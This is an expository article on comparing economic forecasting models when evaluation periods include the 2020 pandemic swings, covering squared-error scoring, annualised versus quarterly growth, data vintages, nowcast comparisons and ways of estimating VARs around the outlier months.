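# Comparing economic forecasting models when the test period includes the COVID-19 pandemic

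## What a forecast comparison measures and what 2020 did to it

Central banks, governments and firms rely on forecasts of quantities such as output, inflation and unemployment. The models that produce these forecasts from past data range from simple averages of past values to machine-learning methods and systems with dozens of variables. Researchers usually choose among them by having each one forecast from a series of past dates and comparing the errors. During the COVID-19 pandemic, output in many countries collapsed in the second quarter of 2020 and rebounded in the third. A comparison that includes those two quarters may rank the models mainly by how well they forecast that collapse and rebound.

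### How an out-of-sample comparison works

A model can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in a sample as well as real ones. Economists therefore prefer out-of-sample comparisons, in which each model forecasts data that were not used to estimate it. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, calls such forecasts a reality check on models because they reduce the risks of over-fitting and of data snooping (trying specifications until one happens to look good). She also cites the econometrician Francis Diebold's caution that out-of-sample comparisons may have less statistical power when a researcher wants to examine one particular feature of a model rather than its forecasts.

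The researcher estimates the model's parameters from data up to some date. These data are the estimation sample. She then forecasts a later quarter, compares the forecast with the outcome, moves forward in time and repeats. The quarters she forecasts and checks this way form the evaluation window, and the horizon is the time from the last available data to the forecast quarter. The US comparison in *LGB+* (2026) follows this design, with estimation data beginning in 1961Q2, a first evaluation window from 2007Q2 to 2019Q4, and parameters re-estimated every eight quarters.

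That study uses an expanding window, meaning that the estimation sample keeps all past data and grows. A rolling window has a fixed length, say 60 quarters, and drops its oldest quarter as it adds a new one. An expanding window gives more precise estimates as long as the economy keeps behaving in the same way, while a rolling window eventually drops data that no longer reflect how the economy behaves. Pandemic data stay in a 60-quarter rolling window for fifteen years and then drop out completely, whereas they stay in an expanding window permanently but make up a slightly smaller share of it each quarter.

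Forecast errors are hard to judge on their own, so most comparisons include a benchmark, a simple reference forecast. *The Bewildering Effects of COVID-19 and Other Recessions on Forecast Accuracy Measurements* (Siliverstovs, 2021) forecasts euro area GDP growth with a dynamic factor model, which condenses a set of indicators (here five monthly ones) into a few common movements. The benchmark is the average of all growth rates observed up to the time of the forecast. Any difference in accuracy should then reflect what the five indicators add.

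The scoring needs only a few formulas. If $y_t$ is the outcome in quarter $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ the forecast of it, the forecast error is

$$e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t .$$

A loss function $L(e_t)$ turns the error into a penalty, most often its square. The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) averages the squared errors over an evaluation window of $T$ quarters, and the relative MSFE divides the model's result by the benchmark's:

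$$\text{MSFE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t^2, \qquad \text{relative MSFE} = \frac{\text{MSFE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{MSFE}_{\text{benchmark}}} .$$

A relative MSFE below 1 means that the model did better than the benchmark. Some papers report the ratio minus 1, so −0.61 corresponds to a relative MSFE of 0.39. Others report the ratio of the square roots of the MSFEs (RMSFEs), which moves every ratio closer to 1.

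One further quantity records the contest quarter by quarter. The loss differential is the gap between the two forecasts' losses in a single period:

$$d_t = L\left(e_t^{\text{benchmark}}\right) - L\left(e_t^{\text{model}}\right).$$

The loss differential $d_t$ is the benchmark's loss minus the model's, so it is positive in quarters when the model's loss is smaller. Under squared loss, the average of $d_t$ over the window equals the benchmark's MSFE minus the model's, so every published MSFE comparison also reflects this average. The average is informative when the quarters are similar.

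### The size of the 2020 swings

The quarters of 2020 were unlike the others, but the size of their growth figures depends on how a statistical office reports them. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) reports quarterly growth at annual rates, meaning the change that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. It sets out this convention in its *2023 Comprehensive Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2023). Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, reports the plain change from one quarter to the next.

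BEA first estimated that US output fell at an annual rate of 32.9% in the second quarter of 2020, then revised the figure to 31.7% that August in *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2020 (Second Estimate)* (2020). The familiar "about 32%" comes from these estimates. By December, BEA's *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), Corporate Profits (Revised), and GDP by Industry* (2020) gave 31.4% for the fall and 33.4% for the rebound. Later revisions changed these to 28.0% and 34.9%, the values in *Real Gross Domestic Product*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. BEA's September 2026 annual update covered only the quarters from 2021 on, so these values still stand.

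For the euro area, Siliverstovs used data from early November 2020, which showed GDP falling 11.8% and then rising 12.5%. Eurostat's *GDP and employment flash estimates for the third quarter of 2020* (2020), published ten days later, reported a rise of 12.6%, by far the sharpest since the series began in 1995. The levels in FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product for Euro Area*, updated in June 2026, imply somewhat smaller swings. The table gives all these figures in both conventions.

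| Series and date of the data | 2020Q2, change on quarter | 2020Q3, change on quarter | 2020Q2, annual rate | 2020Q3, annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, December 2020 | −9.0% | +7.5% | −31.4% | +33.4% |
| United States, current | −7.9% | +7.8% | −28.0% | +34.9% |
| Euro area, November 2020 | −11.8% | +12.5% | −39.5% | +60.2% |
| Euro area, June 2026 | −11.1% | +11.5% | −37.5% | +54.7% |

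On a common footing, then, the euro area suffered the deeper fall, although 32 looks far worse than 11.8.

Quarterly falls in output were much smaller in earlier postwar recessions. The worst US quarters between 1947 and 2019 were 1958Q1, at −10.0%, and 2008Q4, at −8.5%, both at annual rates. The euro area's previous largest fall, in early 2009, was about 2.3% on the quarter. According to DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, a May 2026 copy of the BEA series, US growth since 1947 has averaged 3.2% with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The two extreme quarters of 2020 each lie about seven standard deviations from that average, and together they account for about 31% of the total squared deviation across 316 quarters. The revision of the 2020Q2 figure from −32.9% to −28.0%, a change of 4.9 points, was itself larger than one standard deviation.

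The first three quarters of 2020 are hard to fit on an ordinary chart. BEA left them off the scale of a chart of its GDP estimates for 2013 to 2023, and *Sparse Tree-Based Aggregation for Time Series Regressions* (2026) adds a cropped close-up to its plots of squared GDP forecast errors for the same reason. An MSFE, however, includes the squared errors from 2020 in its average at full size.

### An invented example with eighty quarters

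Suppose a simple model and a complex one both forecast GDP growth over 80 quarters. In each of 79 ordinary quarters, the simple model has a squared error of 1.0 and the complex model 1.5. A shock hits in the remaining quarter. The simple model misses by 12 percentage points and the complex model by 8, which gives squared errors of 144 and 64.

| | Simple model | Complex model | Loss differential (simple minus complex) |
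|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in each of 79 ordinary quarters | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Squared error in the shock quarter | 144 | 64 | +80 |
| Sum over 80 quarters | 223 | 182.5 | +40.5 |
| MSFE | 2.79 | 2.28 | +0.51 |

The complex model forecast worse than the simple model in 79 of 80 quarters, but its MSFE relative to that benchmark is 182.5/223, or 0.82, which makes it look about a fifth better. Without the shock quarter, its relative MSFE is 1.5.

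The complex model could come out ahead over the full twenty years without forecasting the shock especially well. Its losses in ordinary times add up to 39.5, so it needs a squared error below 104.5 in the shock quarter. That means a miss smaller than about 10.2 points, which it would achieve by being two points closer than its rival in that one quarter.

The arithmetic is correct, and the complex model did have the smaller average squared error over the period. But the result is a poor guide to the next twenty years. The complex model's squared error is lower by 80 in a shock quarter and higher by 0.5 in each ordinary quarter, so it is the better choice only if such shocks occur more often than about once in 161 quarters, or forty years. A test period with only one shock provides very little evidence about how often they occur.

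Real comparisons showed the same pattern even before the pandemic. In the euro area exercise by Siliverstovs, the factor model's MSFE over 2006 to 2019 was about 61% below that of the historical mean, but in expansions alone it was about 33% higher. The whole advantage came from the financial crisis and the European debt crisis, and Siliverstovs concludes that without recessions nobody would have considered the factor model for forecasting. This may be a little severe, since forecasts matter a great deal in recessions, but it applies to anyone who uses a full-sample average to pick a model for calm periods.

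### Outliers and regime shifts

The example treats the shock as an outlier, one of a few extreme observations that soon pass. A regime shift, by contrast, is a lasting change in how a series behaves. The pandemic years contain a clear case of each.

US GDP growth is the outlier. It was −28.0% in the second quarter of 2020, +34.9% in the third and 4.6% in the fourth, and every quarter since then has stayed within the range of the decades before the pandemic. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (Iacone, Rossini and Viselli, 2024) likewise describes an instability that affected mostly two or three quarters.

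Inflation took a different course, rising in 2021 and staying up. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) reports that consumer price inflation averaged 6.93% that year at annualised monthly rates, while forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of US forecasters, averaged 3.89%. Two years later, inflation had not fully come back down. The price index for consumer spending grew at annual rates of 4.7%, 4.1%, 4.2% and 2.5% in the four quarters to mid-2023, according to BEA's *GDP and the Economy* (2023). Real GDP grew by an unremarkable 2.1% to 2.7% over the same four quarters.

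Stevanović attributes the forecasting failure mainly to the data used for estimation. Most of it came from the Great Moderation, the calm decades that began in the mid-1980s, so models estimated on it predicted stable inflation. A small time-series model estimated on the full sample predicted a flat path near 3.5% for 2021, while the same model estimated on 1973–1980 came much closer to the outcome. This result depends on having picked the right historical parallel, but it suggests that old data that no longer described the economy hurt the inflation forecasts, whereas the trouble with GDP came from a few extreme observations.

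The two cases also produce different patterns of error. An outlier causes one or two very large errors, often of opposite sign, with ordinary errors before and after, whereas a regime shift causes moderate errors in the same direction for years. In an older example from Rossi, forecasts of US inflation by the Federal Reserve and by professional forecasters were too low between 1970 and 1980 and then too high for two decades.

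Two quarters of GDP collapse and rebound provide little evidence about which model will do better in ordinary times, but several years of higher inflation provide a good deal. In *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026), inflation forecasts that used macroeconomic data did no better over 2015–2019 than forecasts based on past inflation alone. Over 2020–2024 they did better, and at the longest horizons their mean absolute error was on average 26.7% lower. A researcher who discarded the later years as abnormal would miss that change.

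The length of the disturbance depends on the variable. *LGB+* resumes its evaluation in 2021Q1 for inflation but only in 2022Q1 for GDP, unemployment and industrial production, because extreme base effects (growth rates measured from an abnormally low or high starting point) distort the quarters in between. A regime shift in the economy also does not guarantee a new ranking of models. Rossi shows that a break in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change, and she recommends examining the performance directly.

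### Where the shock enters a comparison

The most visible effect is on the average loss. When Siliverstovs added the first three quarters of 2020 to his evaluation window, the MSFE in recessions rose about 11-fold for the historical mean, from 2.146 to 24.482, and about 16-fold for the factor model, from 0.577 to 9.030. In expansions, their MSFEs stayed at 0.066 and 0.088, respectively. The higher recession errors also raised the full-sample averages.

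The pandemic quarters also affect the Diebold–Mariano test, which researchers commonly use to check whether the average loss differential is distinguishable from zero given how much the differentials vary. An extreme quarter raises both the average and the variation, so a model's lead can grow while the evidence for it weakens. Iacone and colleagues found that adding three quarters of 2020 to a comparison of US nominal GDP forecasts widened the professional forecasters' lead over a naive forecast of no growth, but the lead was no longer statistically significant.

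The pandemic also affects later forecasts through the models' parameter estimates, and this effect is the easiest to miss. Most estimation methods minimise squared errors, so a few huge observations can strongly influence a model's parameters, just as they can an MSFE. A model estimated on a record fall followed immediately by a record rise may predict a sharp reversal after every fall. Mertens and colleagues (2021) report that the movements of 2020 had strong effects on both the parameters and the forecasts of standard vector autoregressions (VARs), models that predict each of several variables from the past of all of them. Boug, Hungnes and Kurita (2026) studied VARs with built-in long-run relationships between the variables and found that one type of correction for the pandemic observations improved forecasts of household consumption after the pandemic. A ranking can therefore depend on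 2020 even when the evaluation window opens in 2022 and contains only ordinary quarters, because the models were estimated on data that include 2020.

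## Fixing the target, the data release and the information each forecaster had

Before running any model, a researcher chooses the unit for measuring growth, the forecast horizon, the release of official data that counts as the outcome, and the information each forecaster may use. These choices often make little difference to a ranking in calm years, but for the quarters of 2020 they can make a squared error several times larger or smaller.

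### Annual rates, quarterly changes and levels

If GDP grows by a fraction $g$ in a quarter, BEA's annual rate is

$$a = (1+g)^4 - 1 \approx 4g \quad \text{when } g \text{ is small.}$$

An error in annualized quarterly growth is therefore about four times as large as the same error in growth that isn't annualized, and its square is about sixteen times as large. An MSFE of 4 for annualized US growth and an MSFE of 0.25 for quarter-on-quarter euro area growth represent roughly the same accuracy.

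Annualising can change relative MSFEs because it multiplies errors by a factor that depends on the quarterly growth rate, $g$. The factor is about $4(1+g)^3$, which is 3.0 for a 9% fall and 5.0 for a 7.5% rise. If it were always four, the resulting factor of sixteen in the MSFEs would cancel. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Staff Nowcast shows how much this matters. A nowcast is a forecast of the current quarter, or of one just ended, made before official data appear. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) lists the final nowcasts for 2020 from a rebuilt version of the bank's model, alongside BEA's third estimates. The table converts both to quarterly changes.

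| | Nowcast | BEA's third estimate | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020Q2, annual rate | −36.4% | −31.4% | +5.0 | 25.0 |
| 2020Q2, change on quarter | −10.7% | −9.0% | +1.7 | 2.9 |
| 2020Q3, annual rate | +24.9% | +33.4% | +8.5 | 72.3 |
| 2020Q3, change on quarter | +5.7% | +7.5% | +1.8 | 3.1 |

In quarterly terms, the model missed the fall and the rebound by nearly the same amount, but at annual rates its squared error is almost three times as large for the rebound as for the fall. Compounded annual rates therefore favor whichever model came closest in the third quarter. A researcher can avoid this by using four times the change in the logarithm of GDP, which scales all errors in log growth equally.

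A growth target also penalises a model separately for missing the fall and the rebound, whereas a level target depends on where GDP ends up. Suppose GDP is 100 in the first quarter of 2020, falls by 9.0% to 91.0 and then rises by 7.5% to 97.8. In April, model A forecasts no change in either quarter, while model B forecasts a 9% fall followed by a 1% rise. For third-quarter growth, A misses by 7.5 percentage points and B by 6.5, so B does better. For the third-quarter level, A's forecast of 100 misses by 2.2 and B's forecast of 91.9 misses by 5.9, so A does much better even though it missed the collapse.

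Year-on-year growth ranks the models the same way as the level in this case, because both models' data included GDP for the third quarter of 2019. Clements and Hendry (1993) showed in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors* that rankings can switch in this way between levels and differences of the same series. Either target can be appropriate, depending on what the forecast is for. A finance ministry estimating tax revenue probably cares more about the level, and an analyst dating the recovery more about growth.

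### Forecast dates and target dates

Every forecast has two dates, the quarter it was made in and the quarter it describes. Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from forecast errors*, a Bank of England technical paper, write $\hat{y}_{t|t-h}$ for a forecast of quarter $t$ made $h$ quarters earlier. The distinction hardly matters for nowcasts but matters a good deal at longer horizons.

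A forecast of growth over the next four quarters covers the fall in 2020Q2 if it starts from GDP in 2019Q2, 2019Q3, 2019Q4 or 2020Q1. It covers the rebound in 2020Q3 if it starts from any quarter between 2019Q3 and 2020Q2. Together the two quarters affect five forecasts. If a model always forecasts no growth, and GDP is flat in all other quarters, its five errors are −9.0, −2.2, −2.2, −2.2 and +7.5 percentage points. The first forecast covers only the fall, the next three cover both quarters, and the last covers only the rebound. Because the forecasts overlap, their errors are not five separate pieces of evidence. If the target is quarterly growth, each extreme quarter produces only one error at each horizon.

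A researcher who wants a "pre-pandemic" sample must choose whether the forecast date or the target date has to fall before 2020. A four-quarter-ahead forecast made in 2019Q2 targets 2020Q2, so sorting by forecast date keeps the collapse in the sample, while sorting by target date removes it. The choice also matters for a sample that starts after the collapse. At the same horizon, a sample of targets from 2021Q1 onwards includes forecasts made in 2020Q1, as the shock began, whereas a sample of forecasts made from 2021Q1 onwards has its first outcome in 2022Q1.

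Published tables are not always clear about this. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) describes one sample as 2015–19, using forecasts made from February 2015 to November 2019. By that description, the sample would include three-year-ahead forecasts of inflation in 2022. But its RMSFE for three-year-ahead inflation is only 0.5 percentage points. UK inflation reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, and a single miss of eight points among twenty forecasts would raise the RMSFE to about 1.8. The sample must therefore also exclude outcomes from 2022.

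Forecasts that start from the extreme quarters remain in the sample even when those quarters are excluded as targets. The rebuilt New York Fed model began the third quarter of 2020 with a nowcast of −54.1% and moved to +38.0% once the employment figures for May came in. A researcher who wants to avoid both effects has to drop the forecasts that start from the extreme quarters as well as those that target them, which at long horizons can remove much of a short test window.

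### Which release counts as the outcome

Statistical offices revise GDP for years, so a forecast's error depends on which data vintage (the version published at a given date) it is measured against. The rebuilt nowcast of −36.4% for 2020Q2 missed BEA's first estimate by 3.5 percentage points, the third by 5.0 and the current figure of −28.0% by 8.4, so its squared error is 12, 25 or 71. BEA was still revising this period in September 2024, when it raised its figure for average growth from the second quarter of 2020 through 2023 from 5.1% to 5.5% (Stars and Stripes, 2024).

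Abiry and colleagues make the choice of vintage explicit in their definition of a forecast error:

$$\varepsilon_{t|t-h} = y_{t|t+1+k} - \hat{y}_{t|t-h} .$$

Here $y_{t|t+1+k}$ is the value for quarter $t$ as published $k$ quarters after its first release. A larger $k$ gives better-measured outcomes, but it also gives the statistical office more time to change its definitions, so the outcome may no longer be quite what the forecaster was predicting. They set $k = 12$, or three years, and use the latest available figure where three years have not yet passed.

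The choice of data release has a large effect on the measured accuracy of the Bank of England's recent forecasts. For forecasts published from August 2021 to August 2025, the Bank's estimates of year-on-year GDP growth in the quarter of publication had an RMSFE of 0.5 percentage points against first releases and 1.4 against mature data. For wage growth, the figures were 0.7 and 1.1. The gap arises partly because year-on-year growth includes three earlier quarters, which the Bank's staff took as given. A forecaster who predicts the current quarter perfectly will still have an error if the Office for National Statistics later revises those earlier quarters.

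The Bank's summary extends the finding to labour-market variables in general, but its detailed figures are more mixed. The RMSFE for unemployment is the same against either vintage, and the RMSFE for GDP growth one year ahead is slightly lower against mature data, at 1.2 points rather than 1.4. Only the first five of the sixteen quarters in that comparison had a three-year-old figure by November 2025, so most of the "mature" data don't meet the Bank's own definition.

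The choice of data vintage can affect how models rank as well as how accurate each one appears. Almuzara and colleagues scored the New York Fed's old and rebuilt models over 2006–2019, using forecasts made one month before BEA's first estimate. The old model had a slightly lower MSFE against the first estimate (1.4 versus 1.5) and a slightly higher one against the third (2.5 versus 2.4). These gaps are too small to favour either model, but a paper that reported only one vintage would seem to show that one was better.

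Coroneo (2025) notes in *Forecasting for monetary policy* that data revisions cause serious difficulties for evaluating GDP forecasts but much less for inflation. The UK consumer price index is not revised after its first publication. For GDP, the sensible choice of target data depends on what the forecasters were trying to predict. Nowcasters usually try to predict the first release, while a central bank may care more about what the economy was really doing. Reporting results against both the first release and revised data takes little extra work.

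Data vintages matter for a model's inputs too, because a model estimated today on revised data for 2020 uses better figures than anyone had in 2020. Abiry and colleagues therefore re-estimate their benchmark models each quarter using only the data available at the time.

### Information outside the official statistics

Even with the right vintages, two forecasters may not have had the same information. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's nowcasting model, GDPNow, forecasts 13 components of GDP from monthly data, much of it the same data that BEA uses. When a month's figures have not been published, the model estimates them from other indicators. Nobody adjusts the result by judgement, and the Atlanta Fed does not change the code for a quarter until BEA has published its first estimate. Professional forecasters can use judgement and change their models during the quarter.

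Before the pandemic, this made little difference. According to Higgins and McTier, in *An Evaluation of GDP Nowcasts during the Pandemic*, GDPNow and the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists both had mean absolute errors (the average size of a miss, ignoring its sign) of about 0.5 percentage points in the preceding five and a half years. From the start of the pandemic to the first quarter of 2022, GDPNow's error averaged 1.9 points and the survey's 1.7. The gap between GDPNow and another survey, Blue Chip, was wider early in the pandemic. Between 2020Q1 and 2021Q2, GDPNow's error averaged 2.20 points and Blue Chip's 1.58, compared with 0.51 and 0.52 before the pandemic (Atlanta Fed, 2021).

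The timing of data explains much of the gap. When people stopped travelling and eating out in March 2020, official spending figures for that month were still weeks away, so GDPNow had to estimate March from relationships that held in normal times. Higgins, in *How Has GDPNow Performed during the Pandemic?*, notes that professional forecasters could use data on personal mobility, government restrictions and frequent measures of consumer spending. They also knew when Congress had approved payments to households. Transport, leisure and hospitality accounted for half the fall in consumer spending in the first half of 2020, so timely data on those sectors were unusually valuable.

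The pattern of errors supports this explanation. GDPNow's forecasts from about 20 days before each release were especially poor relative to those of individual forecasters in the Wall Street Journal survey in only two pandemic quarters, 2020Q1 and 2020Q4. In both quarters, rising infections reduced mobility before the official data could reflect it.

Information was only one of the differences between the forecasters. The survey figure is an average of roughly 40 to 60 forecasts, and averages tend to be more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in them. GDPNow's equations had also started to extrapolate the swings of 2020. For the first quarter of 2021, the model forecast that state and local government spending would rise at an annual rate of 14.6%, but BEA's first estimate was 1.7%. The professionals were not always more accurate than GDPNow. In the first quarter of 2022, GDP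 fell at an annual rate of 1.4%, when GDPNow had forecast growth of 0.4% and most economists about 1%.

A survey's lead over a model in 2020 is therefore weak evidence about whether economists' methods are better than the model's equations. To compare methods, a researcher has to bring the information sets closer together. She can at least match forecast dates, as the Atlanta Fed did by pairing each survey with the GDPNow estimate available at about the same time. She can also give a model some of the forecasters' information, as Abiry and colleagues did with a VAR for UK inflation over 2015–2025. On its own, the VAR had an RMSFE 3.49 times the Bank's one quarter ahead. When they conditioned it on the Bank's near-term expectations and its assumptions about variables such as interest rates, the ratio fell to 1.00. Four quarters ahead, the ratio fell from 1.73 to 1.13. Much of the Bank's apparent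 advantage over the VAR thus came from what the Bank knew or assumed about the near future.

### A suspended nowcast and its rebuilt successor

Forecasters sometimes stop publishing. The New York Fed had issued its Staff Nowcast every week since April 2016, but suspended it in early September 2021, citing the volatility of the data, as the Reuters columnist McGeever reported at the time. Two weeks earlier, the model's estimate of growth in that quarter had been 3.5%. The New York Fed (2023) relaunched the nowcast with a revised model on 8 September 2023, so no final published nowcast exists for the eight quarters from 2021Q3 to 2023Q2.

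Such a gap can distort a comparison because forecasters tend to stop when forecasting is hard. Averaging each forecaster's errors over only the quarters it covered then favors the one that stopped. The missing quarters include the surprise fall in GDP in early 2022, which counts against GDPNow and the surveys because they kept forecasting. Even the rebuilt New York Fed model missed BEA's first estimate by an average of 2.6 percentage points over the first seven missing quarters.

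The usual remedy is to score all forecasters only on the quarters they have in common. This makes the comparison fair, but it removes eight quarters of evidence about the forecasters who continued, and the ranking covers only the periods when the suspended model was running. A researcher should therefore report the common-sample result alongside the other forecasters' full records, and list the missing quarters.

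The new model's estimates for past dates are a poor way to fill the gap, because the model was designed with hindsight. Almuzara and colleagues produced these estimates from 2006 onwards, re-estimating the model every quarter with the data vintages available at the time. But the model includes a "COVID" factor, a common movement in several series that operates only from March to September 2020. In the reconstruction, this factor switches on with the estimates of 1 April 2020, when no one could have known that the model would need it or that it should switch off after September. The New York Fed team acknowledge this and call the results "historical reconstructions".

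*Nowcast bleg* (2020), a post on the economics blog The Money Illusion, reports that the New York Fed's email of 31 July 2020 put second-quarter growth at −13.75%. BEA's first estimate was −32.9%. The rebuilt model's −36.4% is far closer, but its designers knew what had happened in 2020, so it cannot show that the New York Fed would have beaten GDPNow or the surveys at the time.

The same caution applies to smaller changes to a model. Higgins and McTier compared the original GDPNow with a "COVID-adjusted" version, in use since early 2022, over the five quarters from 2021Q1 to 2022Q1. The adjusted version forecast state and local government spending clearly better, but the Atlanta Fed had adjusted the model in response to the original version's errors in those same forecasts. Pretrained forecasting models raise a related problem when their training data already include 2020.

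Researchers can still use a rebuilt model if they label it as a reconstruction and keep it separate from published forecasts. *Nowcasting using regression on signatures* (2023) does something similar with the New York Fed's original model, using both the published nowcasts and a version re-estimated on public data as benchmarks. For a model designed after 2020, the clean test begins with the first quarter it forecast after its design was fixed. For the revised Staff Nowcast, that is the third quarter of 2023.

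## Estimating the models when pandemic data enter the sample

Economists have proposed several ways to keep 2020 data from distorting a model's parameters. They mostly agree on how to treat the parameters but disagree on how uncertain the resulting forecasts should be.

### How two quarters change a coefficient

A first-order autoregression forecasts next quarter's growth as a fraction $\phi$ of this quarter's, with both measured as deviations from average growth:

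$$y_t = \phi\, y_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad \hat{\phi} = \frac{\sum y_{t-1}\, y_t}{\sum y_{t-1}^2}.$$

The second formula is the least-squares estimate, the value of $\phi$ that minimises the sum of squared errors. Suppose the true $\phi$ is 0.4 and growth has a variance of 0.25 over 80 ordinary quarters, so it typically strays half a point from its average. The denominator is then about 20 and the numerator about 8. Suppose growth then drops to 10 points below average, jumps to 10 points above it and returns to average.

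| Quarter | Previous growth | Current growth | Added to numerator | Added to denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rebound | −10 | +10 | −100 | 100 |
| Quarter after | +10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The new estimate is (8 − 100)/(20 + 200), or −0.42. When growth is one point below average, the old model forecasts growth 0.4 points below average for the next quarter, and the new one forecasts 0.42 points above. If the economy still behaves as it did before, the MSFE one quarter ahead rises from 0.21 to 0.38. The historical mean's MSFE stays at 0.25 because −10 and +10 cancel in the average. The autoregression's MSFE relative to that benchmark therefore rises from 0.84 to 1.51, even in an evaluation window of only ordinary quarters.

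In an expanding window, the damage is nearly permanent. Each new ordinary quarter adds only about 0.1 to the numerator, so the estimate would need some 920 quarters, or 230 years, just to rise to zero.

The case in the last row of the table is easy to overlook. A researcher who deletes the fall and the rebound but keeps the next quarter still has a +10 among her predictors, and her estimate is 8/120, or 0.07. In a model with twelve monthly lags, an extreme month stays among the predictors for a full year.

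Pandemic data distorted models in actual use just as badly. In a monthly VAR of US employment, consumption and prices, Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, found that including unadjusted data from March to May 2020 produced explosive responses to a shock. Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing COVID-19 outliers in BVARs with stochastic volatility*, estimated a standard 16-variable VAR on data through April 2020. Its median forecast for payroll growth in May was −136% at an annual rate (figures below −100% are possible because they annualise log changes), but employment rose that month.

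Pandemic data can also distort a model's estimates in less obvious ways. *The COVID-19 shock and challenges for time series models* (Bobeica and Hartwig, 2021) estimated Phillips curves for the euro area. These equations relate inflation to the strength of the economy. Adding the first three quarters of 2020 made the estimated effect of economic activity on inflation about 40 to 50% smaller. The change was not statistically significant, but it altered the inflation forecasts.

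### The rolling-window dilemma

A rolling window eventually drops the pandemic data, but until then it makes the problem slightly worse, because a shorter sample has fewer ordinary quarters to offset the extreme ones. In the example, the estimate is −0.48 with a 20-quarter window and −0.44 with a 60-quarter window.

The estimates also jump when the extreme quarters leave the estimation window. If the fall came in 2020Q2, the 60-quarter estimate stays near −0.44 until the middle of 2035, moves to 0.05 in 2035Q3 and returns to 0.40 in 2035Q4. These jumps would change the forecasts even without any change in the economy. A 20-quarter window went through the same jumps in 2025Q3 and 2025Q4, so a comparison that runs through 2025 may show a model suddenly improving for reasons unrelated to its design.

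Researchers use rolling windows to allow for structural change. *Bayesian VARs of the U.S. economy before and during the pandemic* cites the example of Kapetanios and colleagues, who estimated a 43-variable model of the UK economy this way. Suppose average inflation moves from 2% to 4%. After eight quarters, the mean over a 20-quarter window is 2.8%, while the mean over an expanding sample of 88 quarters is 2.2%, so the short window is the better choice for inflation in this example.

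But a VAR usually contains both inflation and GDP, and all its equations share one estimation sample. A window short enough to follow the rise in inflation gives the GDP collapse more influence, while a window long enough to dilute the collapse a little keeps decades of low inflation. No window length solves both problems, so it is better to deal with the few extreme observations directly and then choose a window that can follow lasting changes.

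### Dropping the crisis months

The simplest treatment is to leave the extreme months out of the estimation sample. Schorfheide and Song (2021) did this in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, using a model of eight monthly and three quarterly US series that they had built years before the pandemic. The model runs at monthly frequency and treats quarterly GDP as an average of three unobserved monthly values, so it can already handle missing data. To drop a month, they treat all its observations as missing.

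They published forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021, with parameters estimated on data up to January 2020. The first forecasts were poor. At the end of April, the median forecast was that GDP would fall 2.8% in the second quarter, but it fell 9.4%, according to the data of August 2021. The forecast for unemployment was 5.2%, and the actual rate was 13.1%. The median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters was much closer on GDP, although its participants had an extra week or two and could use their judgement.

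A month later the model erred in the other direction. Once it included the April data, it forecast that GDP would remain 15 to 20% below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, but GDP recovered fully. The parameters came from clean data, so they did not cause the error. The forecast started from the extreme April observations, and the model carried them forward with the persistence of ordinary recessions.

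Carriero and colleagues explain the same point with an autoregression. A forecast $h$ periods ahead is $\phi^h y_t$, so an outlier in the last observation affects the forecast even if the researcher has kept outliers from distorting the estimate of $\phi$. With $\phi = 0.4$, as in the example, a quarter 10 points below average implies a forecast 4 points below average for the next quarter.

From July 2020 onwards, the model's forecasts were about as accurate as the survey's. Its July forecast of GDP was 3 to 5% higher than the survey median and closer to actual GDP. Both missed the rise in inflation in 2021. The evidence is thin because Schorfheide and Song had only seventeen forecast dates and six survey rounds, and they judged accuracy from plots instead of computing MSFEs.

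For 2021, Schorfheide and Song also compared four ways of estimating the same model: using all the data, ending the sample in January 2020, dropping only March to June 2020, and using the variance scaling of Lenza and Primiceri. The median forecasts were similar, but the ranges around them differed a good deal. Schorfheide and Song recommend dropping only March to June 2020, and repeated this advice in the journal version of the paper (2024).

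### Scaling up the variance of the shocks

Lenza and Primiceri keep the extreme months but give them very little weight. Their VAR is

$$y_t = C + B_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + B_p y_{t-p} + s_t \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0,\Sigma),$$

where $y_t$ now stands for all the variables together and $s_t$ multiplies the size of every shock in month $t$. It equals 1 until February 2020. March, April and May each have their own value, $\bar{s}_0$, $\bar{s}_1$ and $\bar{s}_2$, and after that the factor fades towards 1. If $t^*$ is March 2020, then

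$$s_{t^*+j} = 1 + (\bar{s}_2 - 1)\,\rho^{\,j-2} \quad \text{for } j > 2 .$$

Dividing both sides of the VAR by $s_t$ turns it back into an ordinary regression with constant variance, in which each month has a weight of $1/s_t^2$. The estimates of $s_t$ for March, April and May 2020 are about 17, 70 and 20, so April counts for roughly one five-thousandth of a normal month. In the example above, a factor of 20 in each of the three unusual quarters gives an estimate of 0.38, close to the true 0.4.

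The resulting parameters were very similar to those from a sample ending in February 2020. Lenza and Primiceri therefore accept dropping the pandemic months when estimating parameters. They object to dropping them when forecasting, because a model estimated without them implies that the months ahead will be as calm as the years before the pandemic. In their 2020 working paper, they conclude that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". In the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they say only that it may do so.

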